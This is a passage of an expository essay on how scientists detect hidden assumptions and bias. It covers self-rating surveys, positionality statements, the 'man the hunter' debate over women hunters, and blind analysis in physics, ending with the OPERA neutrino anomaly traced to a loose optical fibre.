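In the first study, 331 American scientists and 312 other educated Americans were randomly assigned to rate either a typical scientist or a typical highly educated person. Both groups rated the scientist higher on all six traits. In the second, 111 scientists and 75 other people rated ten professions, including judges, doctors and journalists. The scientists saw a much larger difference between scientists and everyone else than the other raters did. For open-mindedness, the difference was 1.71 standard deviations among scientists and 0.63 among the other raters.

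The other two studies compared groups within science. Established scientists rated people at their own career stage as more objective, open-minded and honest than early-career scientists, but early-career scientists rated neither group above the other on these traits. Women rated female scientists above male scientists on four of the traits, while men saw a difference only in cooperativeness. Veldkamp and colleagues suggest that scientists favour their own group, and that people who share a paradigm may form such a group.

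Only about 11% of the scientists invited took part, so the volunteers may not be typical of scientists, although random assignment makes the comparisons between ratings fairly reliable. Veldkamp and colleagues did not measure the traits themselves, so they cannot say whether scientists really are more open-minded than judges. The respondents' high opinion of scientists need not conflict with the ecologists' doubts about their colleagues, since Veldkamp's survey compared scientists with other professions, while the ecologists compared their colleagues with themselves.

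### Why a survey cannot show that anyone is wrong

These surveys measure how people rate themselves relative to others. If nearly everyone in a group claims to be less biased than the group's average, some of them are probably mistaken, but the figures do not show which ones.

Pronin and colleagues supposed that half of the 91 students in their experiment, or 46, really were better than average. Sixty students insisted that they were, so at least 14 must have been wrong, but any one of the 60 could still believe that she was among the 46. The figure of 14 also depends on the assumption that only half can be above average. A few very selfish students could pull the average down far enough to put most of the others above it.

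The ecologists had another reason to rate their own work more favourably than their colleagues'. Three-quarters said they took measures against bias, but only 61% said they reported these measures in their papers. Ecologists know every precaution they have taken themselves, but if they judge colleagues by their papers, they will miss the precautions that went unreported. The respondents may also have been more careful than average, as Farrar and colleagues point out about their own sample.

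Shared assumptions pose a bigger problem for the method. Suppose every ecologist used the same mistaken way of measuring leaf damage. They would all make the same error, so a respondent who rated her work as no more biased than her colleagues' would be correct, and her answer would not reveal the error. Surveys also can't show whether researchers' personal opinions affect their results. Testing that requires a different design, such as having many teams with known opinions analyse the same data.

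### Positionality statements

Some journals now ask authors to include a *positionality statement*, also called a reflexivity statement, which describes who they are in relation to their work. The idea comes from anthropology and sociology. *Using positionality and reflexivity to support equity in partnership-driven research* explains that ethnographers, who live among the people they study, used it to examine their own implicit assumptions about other cultures. *Reflexivity* is the wider habit of thinking about how one's beliefs and background affect one's research.

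*Improving transparency in conservation social science research* suggests that authors writing a positionality statement consider how their values, disciplines and research philosophies influenced their approach, as well as social characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, class and religion. In practice, most statements disclose sex, gender identity, race and similar traits, according to an UnHerd article by the sociologist Jukka Savolainen. He reports that a paediatrics journal cited the lack of a statement as one reason for rejecting a paper.

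The case for positionality statements is strongest in qualitative research. An interviewer can affect the answers, because people may tell a young local woman things that they would not tell a foreign professor. Readers who know who asked the questions can interpret the answers better. Soedirgo and Glas add in *Toward active reflexivity* (2020) that a researcher's position includes her professional experience and politics as well as her demographic traits, and that different parts of it matter in different settings. In *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, Pownall and Cordoba extend the argument to quantitative work, because they hold that the people who conduct any study influence it.

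Feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding made a stronger claim when they developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that what people can know depends partly on their social position, and that people with less power are sometimes better placed to notice what those with more power take for granted. A servant, for example, has to understand her employer's household as well as her own, while her employer can ignore hers. Reality's Last Stand, a blog hostile to positionality statements, objects that supporters have extended this "epistemic privilege" to scientific truths. The objection has force if someone's position is supposed to prove her conclusions, but much less if it only helps her ask a question that others can then investigate.

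Standpoint theory supports recruiting people with different backgrounds more strongly than it supports asking insiders to describe themselves. If someone's unusual position helps her see an assumption, it does so whether or not she publishes a paragraph about that position.

Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, make three objections to positionality statements. They argue that nobody can write a credible one, because the author's position also influences the statement. They also consider the statements unnecessary, since science reduces bias through collective scrutiny, not individual biographies. Finally, they argue that personal disclosures undermine the impartial treatment of research.

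The blind-spot experiments support the objection about credibility, since most students could not see a bias they had just displayed, even with a description of it in front of them. But "impossible" is too strong, because 19 of the 79 admitted it. Authors can also report facts, such as their training, without knowing how those facts influenced them. But they would have to decide which facts to include, a difficulty Glessmer (2024) raises in her summary of the paper.

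Savolainen and colleagues would rather improve competition between scholars. That helps against personal bias but not against an assumption that all the competitors share. Lord Rayleigh's paper is a precedent for their worry about impartiality, because its fate depended on whether his name was on it. Disclosure can also harm authors. Glessmer reports the argument that journals and reviewers hold power over authors, and that pressing authors to reveal a minority identity without acknowledging this power is dangerous.

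Scholars who share the political aims behind positionality statements have criticised them too. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, argue that researchers who confess their privilege can reinforce the hierarchy they mean to expose. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, writes that thin statements let scholars feel innocent without giving up any power. Karhulahti (2024) defends the statements in *Positionality statements in science*, but claims only that they can help in many fields if authors understand what they are for. *Positionality Powers* (2026), a conference paper titled in response to Savolainen and colleagues, describes the statement as a way to tell readers how far a study's findings apply. The objection about self-knowledge is weaker against this defence, which depends on what readers can do with the information.

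Both sides have argued mostly from principle, but a direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of authors to write a statement before planning a study, then have independent judges compare how many assumptions each half identified or changed.

Priestley's mistake with nitric oxide suggests what such a test might find. He could have declared that he was a clergyman and believed in phlogiston, both relevant facts, but not the assumption behind his fixed proportions, because he did not know he was making it. A reader who learned the proportions, however, could have tried others. Zvereva and Kozlov propose something closer to this for ecology. They want journals to require every paper to describe the steps taken against bias, which researchers can report however well they know themselves.

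## Man the hunter: an assumption challenged by newcomers to a field

Researchers who cannot find an assumption by examining their own thinking may still learn of it from someone who does not share it. This happened in anthropology in the 1970s, when more women were entering the field and some of them challenged an account of human evolution that gave men most of the credit.

### Hunting as the engine of human evolution

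In 1968 Richard Lee and Irven DeVore published *Man the Hunter*, a collection of papers on foragers, people who live mostly on wild plants and animals. Its title became a name for the view, common in the 1960s, that hunting by men made us human. Supporters of this view argued that killing large animals took weapons, planning and cooperation, so evolution favoured men who were good at all three. They thought this explained our tools, social life and large brains, and that women, who gathered plants and looked after children, contributed little to the change.

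Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, finds a similar idea in Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin argued that men had sharpened their minds by hunting, making weapons and fighting off enemies. He thought it fortunate that fathers pass these gains on to their daughters too, since otherwise men would have surpassed women in intellect as far as the peacock surpasses the peahen in plumage.

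Evidence against the hunting account appeared in *Man the Hunter* itself. According to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, James Woodburn reported there that Hadza men in northern Tanzania rarely killed large game. Plants made up most of the Hadza diet, and women fed themselves and their children largely on what they gathered. The men gathered plants for themselves while hunting. In Kuhn's terms, Woodburn had reported an anomaly that supporters of the hunting account could read in the same book.

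### One set of tools, two accounts

In the 1970s the anthropologists Sally Slocum, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman proposed that women's gathering accounted for much of what others credited to hunting. The philosopher Helen Longino and Ruth Doell compared the two accounts in 1983, and Okruhlik quotes their summary. On the gathering account, women had more reason to invent tools because they needed extra food during pregnancy and breastfeeding. They made tools to dig, to carry and prepare food, and to defend themselves against predators while gathering. The proposal fitted estimates that women gatherers supplied up to 80% of the diet in hunter-gatherer societies.

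An archaeologist who believes that hunting led to tools will probably interpret a chipped stone as a tool for killing or butchering animals. One who believes that gathering led to tools can interpret the same stone as a tool for cutting up roots. Hunting theorists concentrated on stone, while gathering theorists thought that tools had begun much earlier, with sticks and reeds. These rot, so archaeologists would find much the same things in the ground whether or not women had used them. This made the gathering account hard to confirm or refute. Okruhlik argues that the account was useful even if false, because having a rival showed how much of the usual interpretation came from an assumption about men.

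Graves provide a clearer example of the same object being interpreted in two ways. *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (Anderson, Chilczuk et al., 2023) describes a 9,000-year-old burial at Wilamaya Patjxa in the Peruvian Andes, where a woman lay with stone points and tools for processing animals. According to the paper, researchers usually presume that points buried with a man are hunting tools, but are harder to persuade when the skeleton is a woman's.

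The points from the woman's grave, and those from the grave of a man who lived at about the same time, show wear from use both as projectiles and as knives. *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* concludes that both people probably hunted large mammals. The wear shows how people used the points but not who used them, and mourners might have given the woman a man's tools. The researchers think this unlikely, because people in recorded societies usually bury a person with objects that reflect the work that person did. That may be right, but it is another background belief, and their conclusion depends on it.

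### Longino's conditions for effective criticism

Longino's general theory explains such cases. *How Values Can Be Good for Science* argues that data never support a hypothesis on their own. Suppose that people with more of a certain hormone show more of a certain behaviour. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume hormones regulate processes of this kind. The data would look the same if the behaviour raised the hormone level instead. Longino calls such beliefs *background assumptions*. Scientists seldom state them and no mechanical procedure can eliminate them, so social values can enter through them even when everyone reasons carefully.

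Since nobody can reason without background assumptions, Longino looks for objectivity in how a community criticises them. She gives four conditions for effective criticism. The community needs recognised venues for it, such as journals and conferences. It also has to respond to criticism and sometimes change its views, which she calls *uptake*. Critics need public standards to appeal to, and those standards must be open to criticism too. The fourth condition is *tempered equality of intellectual authority*, roughly that every qualified person's arguments deserve a hearing whatever her status, though expertise still counts. Woodburn's chapter had a venue, but it seems to have had little uptake among people who went on describing early men as the providers.

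A community could meet all four conditions and still keep a false assumption. Longino admits that an assumption shared by every member escapes criticism, and may even gain strength because it persists in a community that criticises everything else effectively. Okruhlik explains that more rigorous testing would not help, because scientists can compare a hypothesis only with rivals that somebody has proposed. If all the hypotheses share an assumption, the tests will pick out the best of them, and the assumption will look better confirmed each time.

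Her examples include the nineteenth-century search for a physical cause of women's supposedly lower intelligence. Scientists first pointed to men's larger brains, but by that measure elephants would be cleverer than people. They tried brain size relative to body size, found that it favoured women, and dropped it. They compared the bones of the face with those of the skull, but that measure failed for birds. Then they attributed intelligence to the frontal lobes, which they believed were larger in men. When newer research attributed it to the parietal lobes, which they had believed were larger in women, they re-evaluated the data and decided that women's were smaller. Throughout, they kept believing that women were less intelligent by nature.

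Longino therefore wants communities to accept criticism from outside as well as inside. She concedes that the right outsiders may live too far away, or may not have been born yet, so she treats every background assumption as only provisionally justified. Scientists who learn that an assumption is optional need not give it up, but they should hold it with less confidence. Rolin (2021) notes that Longino calls for a diversity of perspectives in addition to the four conditions.

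The philosopher Justin Biddle objects that the theory presupposes people who are open to any criticism. He argues that such people could in principle criticise their own beliefs, so they would not need a community. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even completely open people need a community to maintain objectivity. Okruhlik's argument supports this reply, because being willing to consider a rival hypothesis does not help until somebody has thought of one. Kuhn, for example, did not want to misread Aristotle, but he still began with the wrong questions.

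### Counting the women who hunt

Anderson and colleagues studied how often women hunt in societies that ethnographers have described. They took 391 foraging societies from D-PLACE, an online database of the world's cultures, and read the original reports. For 63 of the societies they found explicit information about who hunted. Women hunted in 50 of these, or 79%. In 41 of the 50, the researchers could tell whether women set out to hunt or only killed animals when they had the chance, and in 36 of those the women set out to hunt. The researchers found the size of the prey for 45 of the societies. Women hunted large game in 15 of these, and game of every size in two more.

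Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite a far lower estimate from 2009, which found women hunting in 13 of 179 societies, about 7%. In *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* (Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024), fifteen specialists on foragers examined the new study and found that 22 of its 63 societies were not in D-PLACE. They also found that the sample omitted 18 societies that were in the database and had good descriptions of hunting. Nine of these descriptions stated that women did not hunt, and the other nine mentioned only men's hunting.

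The omitted societies affect the result much more than the added ones. Women hunted in 18 of the 22 societies (82%) from outside the database, which Venkataraman and colleagues took as a sign of biased selection. But Anderson and colleagues had also recorded women hunting in 32 of the 41 societies (78%) from inside it, so the added societies hardly changed the overall share of 79%. Including the 18 omitted societies would have lowered that share to 62%.

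The critics also reread the sources. Anderson and colleagues had recorded only whether women hunted, so one report of a woman killing an animal counted as much as daily hunting. They were inconsistent in how they treated similar evidence. They listed the Jahai of Malaysia as having no women hunters because an ethnographer had written that women never hunt, but they listed the !Kung of southern Africa as having them despite almost the same statement. They also counted the !Kung twice, under two names.

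In 8 of the 50 societies, the critics found either no evidence that women hunted or evidence that they did not. In 8 more, women hunted only rarely. But the critics also found evidence of women hunting in 2 of the 13 societies listed as having no women hunters. By their count, women hunted sometimes or frequently in 35 of the 63 societies (56%), and hunted big game this often in 9 (14%). They warn that these figures come from the same skewed sample and so do not describe foragers in general.

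Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2024) responded in *Correction* by publishing page numbers for their sources and explaining their method more fully, but they did not revise the 79%. Venkataraman and colleagues had objected that five of the societies were farming societies. Anderson and colleagues defended a broad meaning of "forager" and pointed out that women also hunted in four of those five.

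The exchange met Longino's conditions fairly well. Both sides published in journals, and both accepted that readers should be able to trace each figure to a passage in a source. Uptake of the criticism was only partial, because the correction does not explain why the 18 societies were missing.

Anderson and colleagues left out every society whose sources did not give the sex of the hunters, which may have inflated the share of societies in which they found women hunting. An ethnographer who assumes that hunters are men has little reason to say so, but may well mention a woman who hunts. If so, the old assumption would have removed many societies with only male hunters from the sample. It could also have led ethnographers to overlook women who hunted, and the critics grant that twentieth-century observers may have been biased. Counting published descriptions cannot show which effect was larger.

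### Did a new assumption replace the old one?

Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that "we should not replace one myth with another". Neither side in this dispute believes that women never hunt. Venkataraman told PsyPost, in *Scientists say media storm around myth of man the hunter study*, that anthropologists had long recognised that women sometimes do. He called the press coverage "completely unjustified and misleading". One newspaper ran a headline saying that women have always hunted as much as men. Anderson and colleagues could not have shown this, because the sources rarely recorded how much women killed.

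Two researchers went further in an essay for the magazine SAPIENS, writing that "Gendered labor roles did not exist in the Paleolithic era", a period they date from 3.3 million to 12,000 years ago. They argue partly from anatomy, including evidence that female bodies are adapted for endurance. But if women's bodies suited them to hunting, this shows only that they could have hunted, not that men and women did the same work. The ethnographic count does not show that either, since Anderson and colleagues did not compare how men and women divided gathering, cooking or childcare.

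The claim in SAPIENS is as sweeping as the one it was meant to correct. But specialists have openly disputed claims like it, so it is not the kind of shared assumption that goes unnoticed.

The idea that hunting is the work that matters most is harder to notice. The women who proposed the gathering account in the 1970s challenged it directly. Fifty years later, much of the argument was again about whether women hunt, as if their importance depended on the answer. Venkataraman and colleagues object that a narrow focus on hunting undervalues other work, such as processing food, fetching water and caring for children. Even the gathering account kept part of the older one, because it still credited human intelligence mainly to one sex, in this case women.

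### Do new paradigms come from newcomers?

Kuhn wrote in *Structure* that people who invent a new paradigm are almost always "either very young, or very new to the field". He thought that because they had not spent years following the old rules, they could see that those rules no longer worked. Herschel, a musician when he discovered Uranus, fits this description, but Copernicus, who had studied Ptolemy's astronomy since he was a student, fits it less well.

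Slocum, Tanner and Zihlman were newcomers only in a loose sense, because they were anthropologists and knew the evidence. Okruhlik thinks the feminist critics stood out for their social and political outlook, which had been rare in science. She does not think that women reason differently from men. She accepts that men could have done the same work, but doesn't think it was a coincidence that the new hypotheses arrived as more women entered universities. Woodburn, a man, had already reported some of the facts that the gathering account relied on.

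Examples like these cannot settle whether Kuhn was right. Young researchers are numerous and everyone is new to a field once, so we would need to know whether the people who invent new ideas are younger or newer to the field than their colleagues. Researchers have tested a related idea from the physicist Max Planck, who said that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) notes that earlier studies gave little support to the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. Those studies looked at who accepts new ideas, so they do not test Kuhn's claim about who invents them.

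Azoulay and colleagues instead studied what happens to a specialty after its leader dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each recent paper with one of these scientists as senior author, an algorithm found other papers on the same subject, using keywords and the words in titles and abstracts but not citations or collaborations. The economists treated each group of papers as a small field, which gave them 3,076 fields. They compared these with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive, matched on factors including the leaders' ages and the number of citations their papers had received.

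After a death, papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Five years later, the rise offset the fall. The increase among non-collaborators was greatest for papers in the most-cited 1% for their year, at about 38%, and there was no increase in the bottom half. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They drew on newer work and tended not to cite the dead scientist.

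This supports half of Kuhn's claim. The people who arrived were new to the field but not necessarily young, since most had already published elsewhere. They worked on the field's main questions rather than starting revolutions, and a citation-based index suggested that their papers seldom displaced earlier work. The economists chose the life sciences partly because research there proceeds within a settled framework, so their results concern what Kuhn called normal science. Citations also cannot show whether the newcomers had noticed an assumption that insiders had missed.

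But the results suggest why useful criticism may never reach a field. The eminent scientists seldom controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only 3 of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only 3 edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous person. When the scientist had an above-average citation record, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death, compared with 4% for the others. A field can therefore fall short of equal intellectual authority even if nobody tries to silence critics.

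Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter fields whose papers covered very similar subjects. Among the most eminent scientists' fields, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 7% in the half with the most similar papers and 22% in the other half. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, researchers who have the most in common may get the least outside help in finding their shared assumptions. The newcomers wrote these papers in place of others, without publishing more overall, so the fields they left may have lost some outside criticism.

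### The assumptions newcomers bring

Newcomers have assumptions too. The women who proposed the gathering account had reasons for wanting it to be true, just as many men had reasons to like the hunting account. Longino accepts this. She argues that since nobody can remove values from science, scientists should address them with "more and different values", so that each set, including the newcomers', meets critics who do not share it. Okruhlik agrees, departing from the stronger versions of standpoint theory. In her view, a woman has no special authority, but a community gains an advantage by including her viewpoint alongside others.

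Longino also limits the role of values. Disliking a theory's social consequences does not justify rejecting it, but is a reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well. For example, a person committed to racial equality might investigate whether anxiety about performance explains differences in IQ scores, as the psychologist Claude Steele has proposed. This takes time and money, but if the alternative fails, the original theory has survived a better test.

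Longino's own work on human behaviour shows a difficulty with this. Some researchers trace differences in behaviour to genes, and others to families and social conditions. Each side accuses the other of political motives, much as the students in the bias experiments saw bias more readily in other people. Longino found that the two sides divide up the possible causes so differently that asking which fits the data better is not meaningful. She concludes that science should keep both, because each finds regularities that the other cannot. But if the two sides have no common data to argue over, they will find it hard to expose each other's assumptions, and both may carry on as before.

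Anthropologists made some progress on women's hunting because they could all look up what an ethnographer had written about the Jahai or the !Kung. Longino thinks a field may need only two or three alternatives, but she gives no rule for choosing them. Researchers who do not know their own assumptions cannot tell in advance which outsiders would disagree.

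## Neutrinos that seemed faster than light: what hiding the result can catch

Physicists can hide the result of a measurement from themselves until they have decided how to analyse it, so that their expectations about the answer cannot influence the analysis. This method does not require them to find the right outsider or to know which of their assumptions is false.

### Measurements that agree too well

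Measurements of physical constants have often stayed close to earlier ones, even when the earlier ones were wrong. Four measurements of the speed of light published between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second below the modern value. In 1941 Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, put it at 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, examined the history of several constants and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors.

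One explanation is that experimenters choose when to stop looking for mistakes. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) quotes a study of the low values from the 1930s, which describes an investigator who keeps searching for errors until his result is close to the accepted one: "Then he stops!" Every correction he makes may be right, but the errors he never looks for bias the result.

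Richard Feynman told a similar story about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement came out slightly low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later results rose only gradually because physicists looked for errors when their result was far above Millikan's and checked less carefully when it was close.

The published values did not rise gradually in this way. Most of the change took three years, as physicists turned from oil drops to X-rays. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists Millikan's value as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs in both 1913 and 1917. X-ray experiments gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, and the modern value is 1.602. One oil-drop experiment in 1936 gave 1.585, further from the modern value than Millikan's. Feynman may still have been right that physicists discarded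 results far from Millikan's, because a list of published values leaves out the ones they threw away.

Klein and Roodman looked for the same effect in newer work. They compared about 83 published measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the average published before each measurement and with the average in 2004. For each comparison they used χ² (chi-squared), the sum of the squared distances between the results and the averages, with each distance measured in units of the result's stated uncertainty. If the averages and the uncertainties are right, χ² should be close to the number of measurements. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the 2004 ones, so the results agreed better with what physicists already believed than with the later averages.

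Klein and Roodman called the effect "not striking" and admitted that they had picked the four quantities themselves. They also noted that experimenters who use the same technique may share an unknown fault, which would make their results agree even if nobody aimed at the earlier value. Hiding the result can keep experimenters from aiming at a value, but it does nothing about a shared fault.

### How blind analysis works

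Frank Dunnington hid a result from himself in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. To calculate the ratio, he needed the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he did not learn the true angle until he had finished the rest of the work. He warned that it was "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

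Physicists now call this *blind analysis*, and a computer usually hides the result. Suppose earlier experiments measured some quantity as 100, and a team's data give 106. Before anyone looks, the computer picks a secret number, say −31, and adds it to every result it displays, so the team sees 75. The team then corrects a fault in a detector, and the displayed result falls to 73.

If the team had watched the real figure fall from 106 to 104, it might have looked for more corrections of the same sort until it reached 100. But the team sees only 73 and doesn't know how far the real figure is from 100, so it has as much reason to look for corrections that raise the figure as for ones that lower it. It finds one that raises the figure to 76. When the team can think of nothing else to check, it commits to its method and asks the computer for the secret number. The result is 76 + 31 = 107, which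 the team publishes, although it is further from 100 than the figure it started with.

In this example the team can still see whether a correction raises or lowers the result. KTeV, an experiment on a slight difference between matter and antimatter, hid that too. Its computer used the formula

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + C

and chose both the sign and the constant C at random. C was typically about 60, in units in which theorists had predicted values from a few up to 15. The physicists had to uncover the sign early to work out some of their uncertainties, but they learned the result itself only a week before they announced it.

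Physicists searching for a rare event need another way to hide the result, because they may have only one or two candidates, and almost any event looks odd enough to reject on close examination. They hide the part of the data where the event would appear, choose their selection rules from the surrounding data, and then look at the hidden part. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did this around 1990 when they searched for a kaon decay that would have broken a conservation law, and they found no events in the hidden part.

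Small choices can add up to a false discovery. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 background events and ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it, so that about 870 survive. If physicists adjust the rules while watching the result, and each rule keeps 1% more events than it should, about 960 will survive. The extra 90 or so are three times the size of a typical chance fluctuation, and many physicists would call that evidence of a new particle. Klein and Roodman concede that a bias of 1% per rule takes some effort to produce.

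In an article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed blind analysis for other sciences. A computer can add random noise or a constant bias to the data, or scramble the labels so that researchers do not know which group is which (Stanford News, 2015). Inside Higher Ed quotes MacCoun and Perlmutter's list of motives that distort inferences, which includes avoiding odd results and helping a student write a strong thesis. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) thought that blinding would also make researchers consider the opposite of what they expect. They wanted tests of how well each technique works, and they expected researchers to need incentives to adopt a method that could take away an attractive result.

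Some physicists doubt they need blind analysis. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that even double-blind medical trials do not stop experimenters who are determined to be biased, and that good physics depends on character. But Klein and Roodman recommend blinding only against unintentional bias. Character is a poor defence against that, since the Stanford students who overrated themselves mostly stood by their ratings even after reading about the bias.

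A more serious worry is that researchers who cannot see all their data will miss something unexpected. Klein and Roodman retell the story of a physicist looking for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that it happened less than once in a million pion decays, so he concentrated on removing background events. It happens about once in ten thousand, and he could have seen it on the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible, or leaving part of the data open for exploration. They also warn that blinding solves "one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter's expectations, which means it cannot correct a faulty instrument.

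### Sixty nanoseconds early

A neutrino is a particle with almost no mass that usually passes through matter without interacting. From 2006, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of neutrinos through 730 km of rock to the Gran Sasso laboratory under a mountain in Italy. About 160 physicists ran a detector there called OPERA to observe neutrinos changing from one type into another. They could also use it to time the journey, which takes light 2.44 milliseconds. Relativity predicts that these neutrinos travel slower than light by less than one part in 10¹⁹, which is far too little to measure.

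CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses 10.5 microseconds long, so nobody could tell which proton had produced a particular neutrino. The physicists added up the recorded shapes of the proton pulses and shifted the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos until the times matched the combined shape. To calculate the speed, they also had to know the distance, synchronise the clocks at both ends, and measure the delay in every cable between a clock and a detector. German and Swiss metrology institutes calibrated the link between the clocks.

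Dario Autiero presented the result at CERN on 23 September 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Autiero, 2011) reports that the physicists blinded the analysis by using timing data from 2006, which they knew were out of date. The old data left out several delays and a recent survey of the distance, so the first answer would be wrong by roughly 1,000 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). It showed the neutrinos arriving 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. When the physicists were satisfied with their new calibrations, they applied all the corrections together, a total of 987.8 nanoseconds. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds before light would have.

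KTeV's secret number was a stronger safeguard than OPERA's method, because anyone in OPERA who added up the corrections as they came in could have guessed roughly what the result would be. But OPERA's result contradicted what nearly every physicist expected, so tuning towards the expected answer cannot have had much effect.

The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, and a chance fluctuation six times that size is extremely unlikely. But a real effect was also unlikely, because in 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away had reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had beaten light by OPERA's margin, about 25 parts in a million, they would have arrived four years before it. Those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could have been right if a neutrino's speed depends on its energy. However, OPERA's physicists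 compared their low-energy and high-energy neutrinos and found no clear difference in speed.

### How the physicists published their doubts

Autiero said in his closing slides that the physicists could not explain the effect by any known error, would keep looking for an unknown one, and would offer no theoretical interpretation. CERN (2011) announced the result as an anomaly that needed independent measurements, and said that earlier tests of relativity made a change to Einstein's theory an unlikely explanation. OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said that the collaboration had found no fault in the instruments after many months of checks. Science in the Net's *Neutrino OPERA experiments*, an article under his name, explains that the collaboration went public because it hoped other physicists would suggest explanations and measure the speed themselves.

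The first new test seemed to support the anomaly. In October and November 2011, CERN sent much shorter pulses, 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so that the physicists could match each neutrino to its pulse. The 20 neutrinos they detected again appeared to arrive early, which ruled out a mistake in fitting the arrival times to the earlier, longer pulses. But the test used the same clocks and cables as before, so a fault in them would have affected both measurements.

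### The loose connection

The clock in OPERA's underground hall got its time from a satellite receiver on the surface through an 8.3 km optical fibre. The physicists had measured the delay along this path in 2006 and again, by a different method, in 2007. The two results agreed at 40,996 nanoseconds, and Autiero's slides listed the uncertainty as 1 nanosecond.

In December 2011, when the beam was off for the winter, the OPERA physicists measured the delay again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues describe the search for the cause in the 2012 revision of OPERA's paper. By the middle of February the physicists had traced the extra delay to a fibre that was not plugged in properly. Too little light reached the device that converted it into an electrical signal, so the signal rose more slowly and took longer to trigger the underground clock. The clock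 therefore ran 73 nanoseconds late and recorded every neutrino as arriving that much too early. The delay returned to its 2006 value when the physicists reconnected the fibre, and the extra delay came back when they deliberately fitted the connectors wrongly.

They found a second fault during the same search. The oscillator that kept the clock running between signals from the surface was fast by about one part in eight million. This made neutrinos seem up to 74 nanoseconds late, depending on when they arrived within each 0.6-second cycle, and so hid part of the effect of the loose fibre. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was less than the uncertainty.

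The physicists worked out when the fibre had come loose. LVD, another detector, stands about 160 metres from OPERA, and particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass nearly horizontally through both. The time between the two detectors' signals changed abruptly by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and changed back in December 2011. All the neutrinos in the original measurement arrived between those dates.

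Both detectors had been recording these particles for years, but nobody had compared the times for this purpose. Le Monnier had likewise recorded the motion of Uranus in his notebooks without comparing one night with the next.

In March 2012 physicists on ICARUS, a Gran Sasso detector with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had travelled at the speed of light. In May CERN sent short pulses again, and four detectors at Gran Sasso timed them. Strassler (2012), in *End of the OPERA Story*, lists the differences from light's arrival time as 2.7 nanoseconds for Borexino, 5.1 for ICARUS, 2.9 for LVD and 1.6 for OPERA, each smaller than its uncertainty. Symmetry's *Neutrino velocity consistent with speed of light* (2012) reports that MINOS, which timed a separate beam in the United States, also found a speed consistent with that of light.

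Four independent measurements of a true zero would all fall within one standard error of zero about one time in five, so the agreement among these four results, which Strassler called almost too consistent, is no sign of tuning. The four also shared a beam and some of the timing at CERN.

Ereditato had by then resigned as spokesman after many members of OPERA supported a vote of no confidence in him. According to Strassler, they thought how he presented the result had damaged the experiment's reputation. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, had praised OPERA's integrity in opening its measurement to scrutiny. Other physicists with a strange result may have noticed both the praise and the resignation.

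### What the blinding did and did not do

Because of blinding, the physicists could not keep adjusting the analysis until the 60-nanosecond discrepancy disappeared. If they had seen the real figure throughout, they might have chosen slightly different corrections or reported larger uncertainties, and published an unremarkable number that was just as wrong. Instead, the anomaly was large and public enough that they and others searched for its cause.

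The blinding could not expose the loose fibre. The physicists assumed that the delay measured in 2006 and 2007 still held in 2009, and they would have made this mistake whether or not they knew the result. Two methods had agreed on the delay, but both measurements were made before the connection failed. At CERN, the physicists had started to monitor the corresponding delay continuously in July 2011, and it varied by less than half a nanosecond. A similar monitor at Gran Sasso would have revealed the fault even if nobody had suspected the connection.

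The physicists searched so hard for an error because they trusted relativity. Bertolucci said in June 2012 that the final result was "what we all expected deep down". Kuhn had written that scientists whose results conflict with their paradigm blame themselves or their tools, and in this case the tools were at fault. It was reasonable to suspect the measurement, because a great deal of evidence supported relativity and a single new measurement contradicted it.

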